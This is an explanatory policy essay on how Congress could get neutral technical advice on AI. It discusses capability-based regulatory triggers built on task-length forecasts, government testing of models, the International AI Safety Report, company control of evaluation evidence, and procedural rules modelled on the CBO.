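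Lobbyists for AI companies are circulating a draft bill with a very different trigger. As Kate Kohn of the Federation of American Scientists described it, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Because this threshold depends on predicted harm, regulators would have to win an argument about a forecast before they could act, and the company would have most of the evidence.

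Triggers based on ability also depend on a forecast, though less obviously. Suppose members think the danger begins when AI can reliably do programming tasks that take a person a month, or about 160 hours, and that a regulator needs 18 months to prepare, as the draft SAFE AI Act assumes. If the length of task that AI can do doubles every four months, it grows about 23-fold in 18 months, so the trigger has to be set at about 7 hours. If it doubles every eight months, the trigger can be set at about 34 hours. METR had measured 3.1 hours by May 2026. At the faster rate, a 7-hour trigger would have gone off by about October, while at the slower rate, a 34-hour trigger would have been more than a year away. Members who disagree about timelines would therefore disagree about where to set the trigger.

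Congress can reduce this problem by shortening the preparation time. If it set up the regulator now and delayed only the expensive duties until the trigger, the regulator might need three months to prepare instead of 18. At the faster rate, the trigger could then be set at about 95 hours, and the disagreement about the pace would matter much less.

The natural candidate to run the tests is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is not established in law. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved Obernolte's bill to change that, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If companies ran the tests themselves, they could choose how hard to push their systems, and they would save money if the systems performed poorly. A company could also use a powerful system internally for months before anyone outside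 tested it, so testing would have to be required before release.

### One review for all governments

Congress can use an existing summary of the science, the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report. About 100 experts worked on the first full edition, published in January 2025, with advice from a panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD. The experts reviewed published research on what AI can do, its risks and ways to reduce them, and made no policy recommendations.

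A committee could use the review as a common starting point. Witnesses could spend their five minutes on where they disagree with it, instead of each defining AI and its risks. It would also make selective reporting easier to catch, because any member could compare a witness's account of the research with a public summary by people from many countries.

The International AI Safety Report is less useful on timelines. Its 2025 edition reported that some experts expected AI to improve slowly, others rapidly and others extremely rapidly. This described the field accurately and preserved minority views that a median would have hidden. But the report gave no probabilities for the three possibilities, so a lawmaker could not use them to decide whether 18 months was too long to wait.

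The review also went out of date before it appeared. The writers finished on December 5, 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had done much better than earlier models on tests of programming and scientific reasoning, and Bengio had to add a note about the results. In October 2025 the team began publishing shorter updates between the yearly editions, which is a good answer to the complaint that large studies are too slow for AI. But the review still isn't written for a particular bill, and members of Congress did not ask for it. OTA's reports were more likely to be read because a committee had requested each one. Republicans' low trust in the National Academies also suggests that many would not defer to an international panel.

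### What companies keep and members avoid

Most of these proposals rely on information that companies choose to release. The R Street letter argues that Congress "depends on the parties it is supposed to check". This dependence is clearer with AI than it was with missile defense, because the secrets belong to private firms. CBO has a right to data from federal agencies, as would the advisor in the Tech CONNECT draft, but neither could obtain the evidence that METR left out of its public account of Anthropic.

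A restored Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) could require AI companies to hand over documents, because the 2023 bill left its board's subpoena power in place. Agencies usually cooperated with OTA without a subpoena, and AI companies would have a similar reason to. But the board would be evenly divided between the parties, so six members of one party could block any request. Congress could avoid a fight over each document by writing access into law, as the SAFE AI draft would do by placing government evaluators inside the companies. Congress could then let the new office see the evaluators' findings in confidence.

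Members who do not want a neutral estimate are harder to help. The sponsors of the 1980 fusion law may have understood that its target date was unlikely to be met and kept it to win larger budgets. Supporters of a bill will rarely ask an office how likely the bill's main assumption is to be wrong. Members can also ask lobbyists, who will reply the same day with answers that members will like better than a neutral analyst's. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, an opinion article by Moran (2026), says that six large technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, or more than 350 in total.

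Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Politico that lawmakers need to "dramatically increase the base knowledge of Congress" to legislate on AI. But Erica Goldman argues that a new office will last only if it has users from the beginning, and the Office of Technology Assessment had too few despite good intentions.

CBO has survived under both parties although its estimates regularly embarrass sponsors, partly because it is neutral. OTA was also neutral in its later years, and the clearer difference is that CBO's estimates are part of the procedure for passing a bill, so they appear whether or not anyone wants them. Congress could do the same for timing statements by adopting a rule that a bill setting a technological deadline or delaying a safety measure can't be considered without one. Members could vote to set the rule aside, as they often do with budget rules, but they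 would have to do it on the record.
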